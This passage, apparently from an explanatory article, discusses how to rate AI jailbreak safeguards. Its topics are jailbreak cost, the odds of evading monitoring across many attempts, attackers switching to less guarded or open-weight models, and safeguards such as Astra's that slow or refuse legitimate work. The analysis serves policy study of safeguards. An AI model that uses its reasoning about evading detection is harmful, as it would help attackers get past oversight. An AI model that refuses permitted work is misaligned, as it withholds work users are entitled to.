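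The scale is less suitable for judging how good a safeguard is. If a rival releases an equally capable model that anyone can jailbreak for $58, a jailbreak of Fable adds less danger and gets a lower rating, even though Fable's filters are no better. Every company could then point to the others' weak safeguards as a reason not to worry about its own. A company that scores its own model has an interest in a low score. OpenAI is also working with industry partners on a common rating system, but a common scale would not settle disputes like the one over Fable unless somebody independent applied it.

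### Is a high price enough?

Anthropic says it aims to make any jailbreak either narrow or very expensive to develop, and to catch successful ones quickly through monitoring. It does not promise to stop every jailbreak, a less realistic standard that no company has met.

Monitoring also works better when a jailbreak takes more attempts. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of being noticed by the company, which then closes the account. An attacker who needs 10 attempts has a 90% chance of finishing unnoticed, while one who needs 300 has only a 5% chance. (The odds are better for an attacker who can easily open new accounts.) Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and admits that it has lost some goodwill by doing so.

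An attacker, though, can use whichever model is easiest to jailbreak among those that can do the job. If Fable refuses, the attacker can try Grok, so Fable's strong safeguards protect the public only from what weaker or less guarded models cannot yet do. Models with downloadable weights make attacks easier still, because anyone can easily remove their refusals and the developer cannot repair copies that people already have. AISI's report put these models four to eight months behind the best closed models in 2025, a gap that had narrowed over the previous two years.

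AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time this gives people to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes easy to obtain. In cybersecurity, a few months may be enough to find and fix many vulnerabilities with the same models that attackers want to use. In biology, the extra time probably helps less, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer than updating software.

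How much a jailbreak must cost to deter attackers also depends on who they are. Fourteen thousand dollars would deter most people with a grudge, but it is trivial for a state-sponsored group like the one that used Claude for espionage in 2025. The price per user also falls if somebody publishes the jailbreak, so no price in this range is enough to protect against weapons that could kill many people.

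Safeguards should still be compared by how much effort attackers need to get past them, as long as companies also report how much the safeguards hinder everyone else. A filter that blocked every request would prevent all jailbreaks but make the model useless. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could slow or stop legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. The company also makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk. This can make attacks harder without blocking as many harmless users, but only if OpenAI identifies the right accounts.
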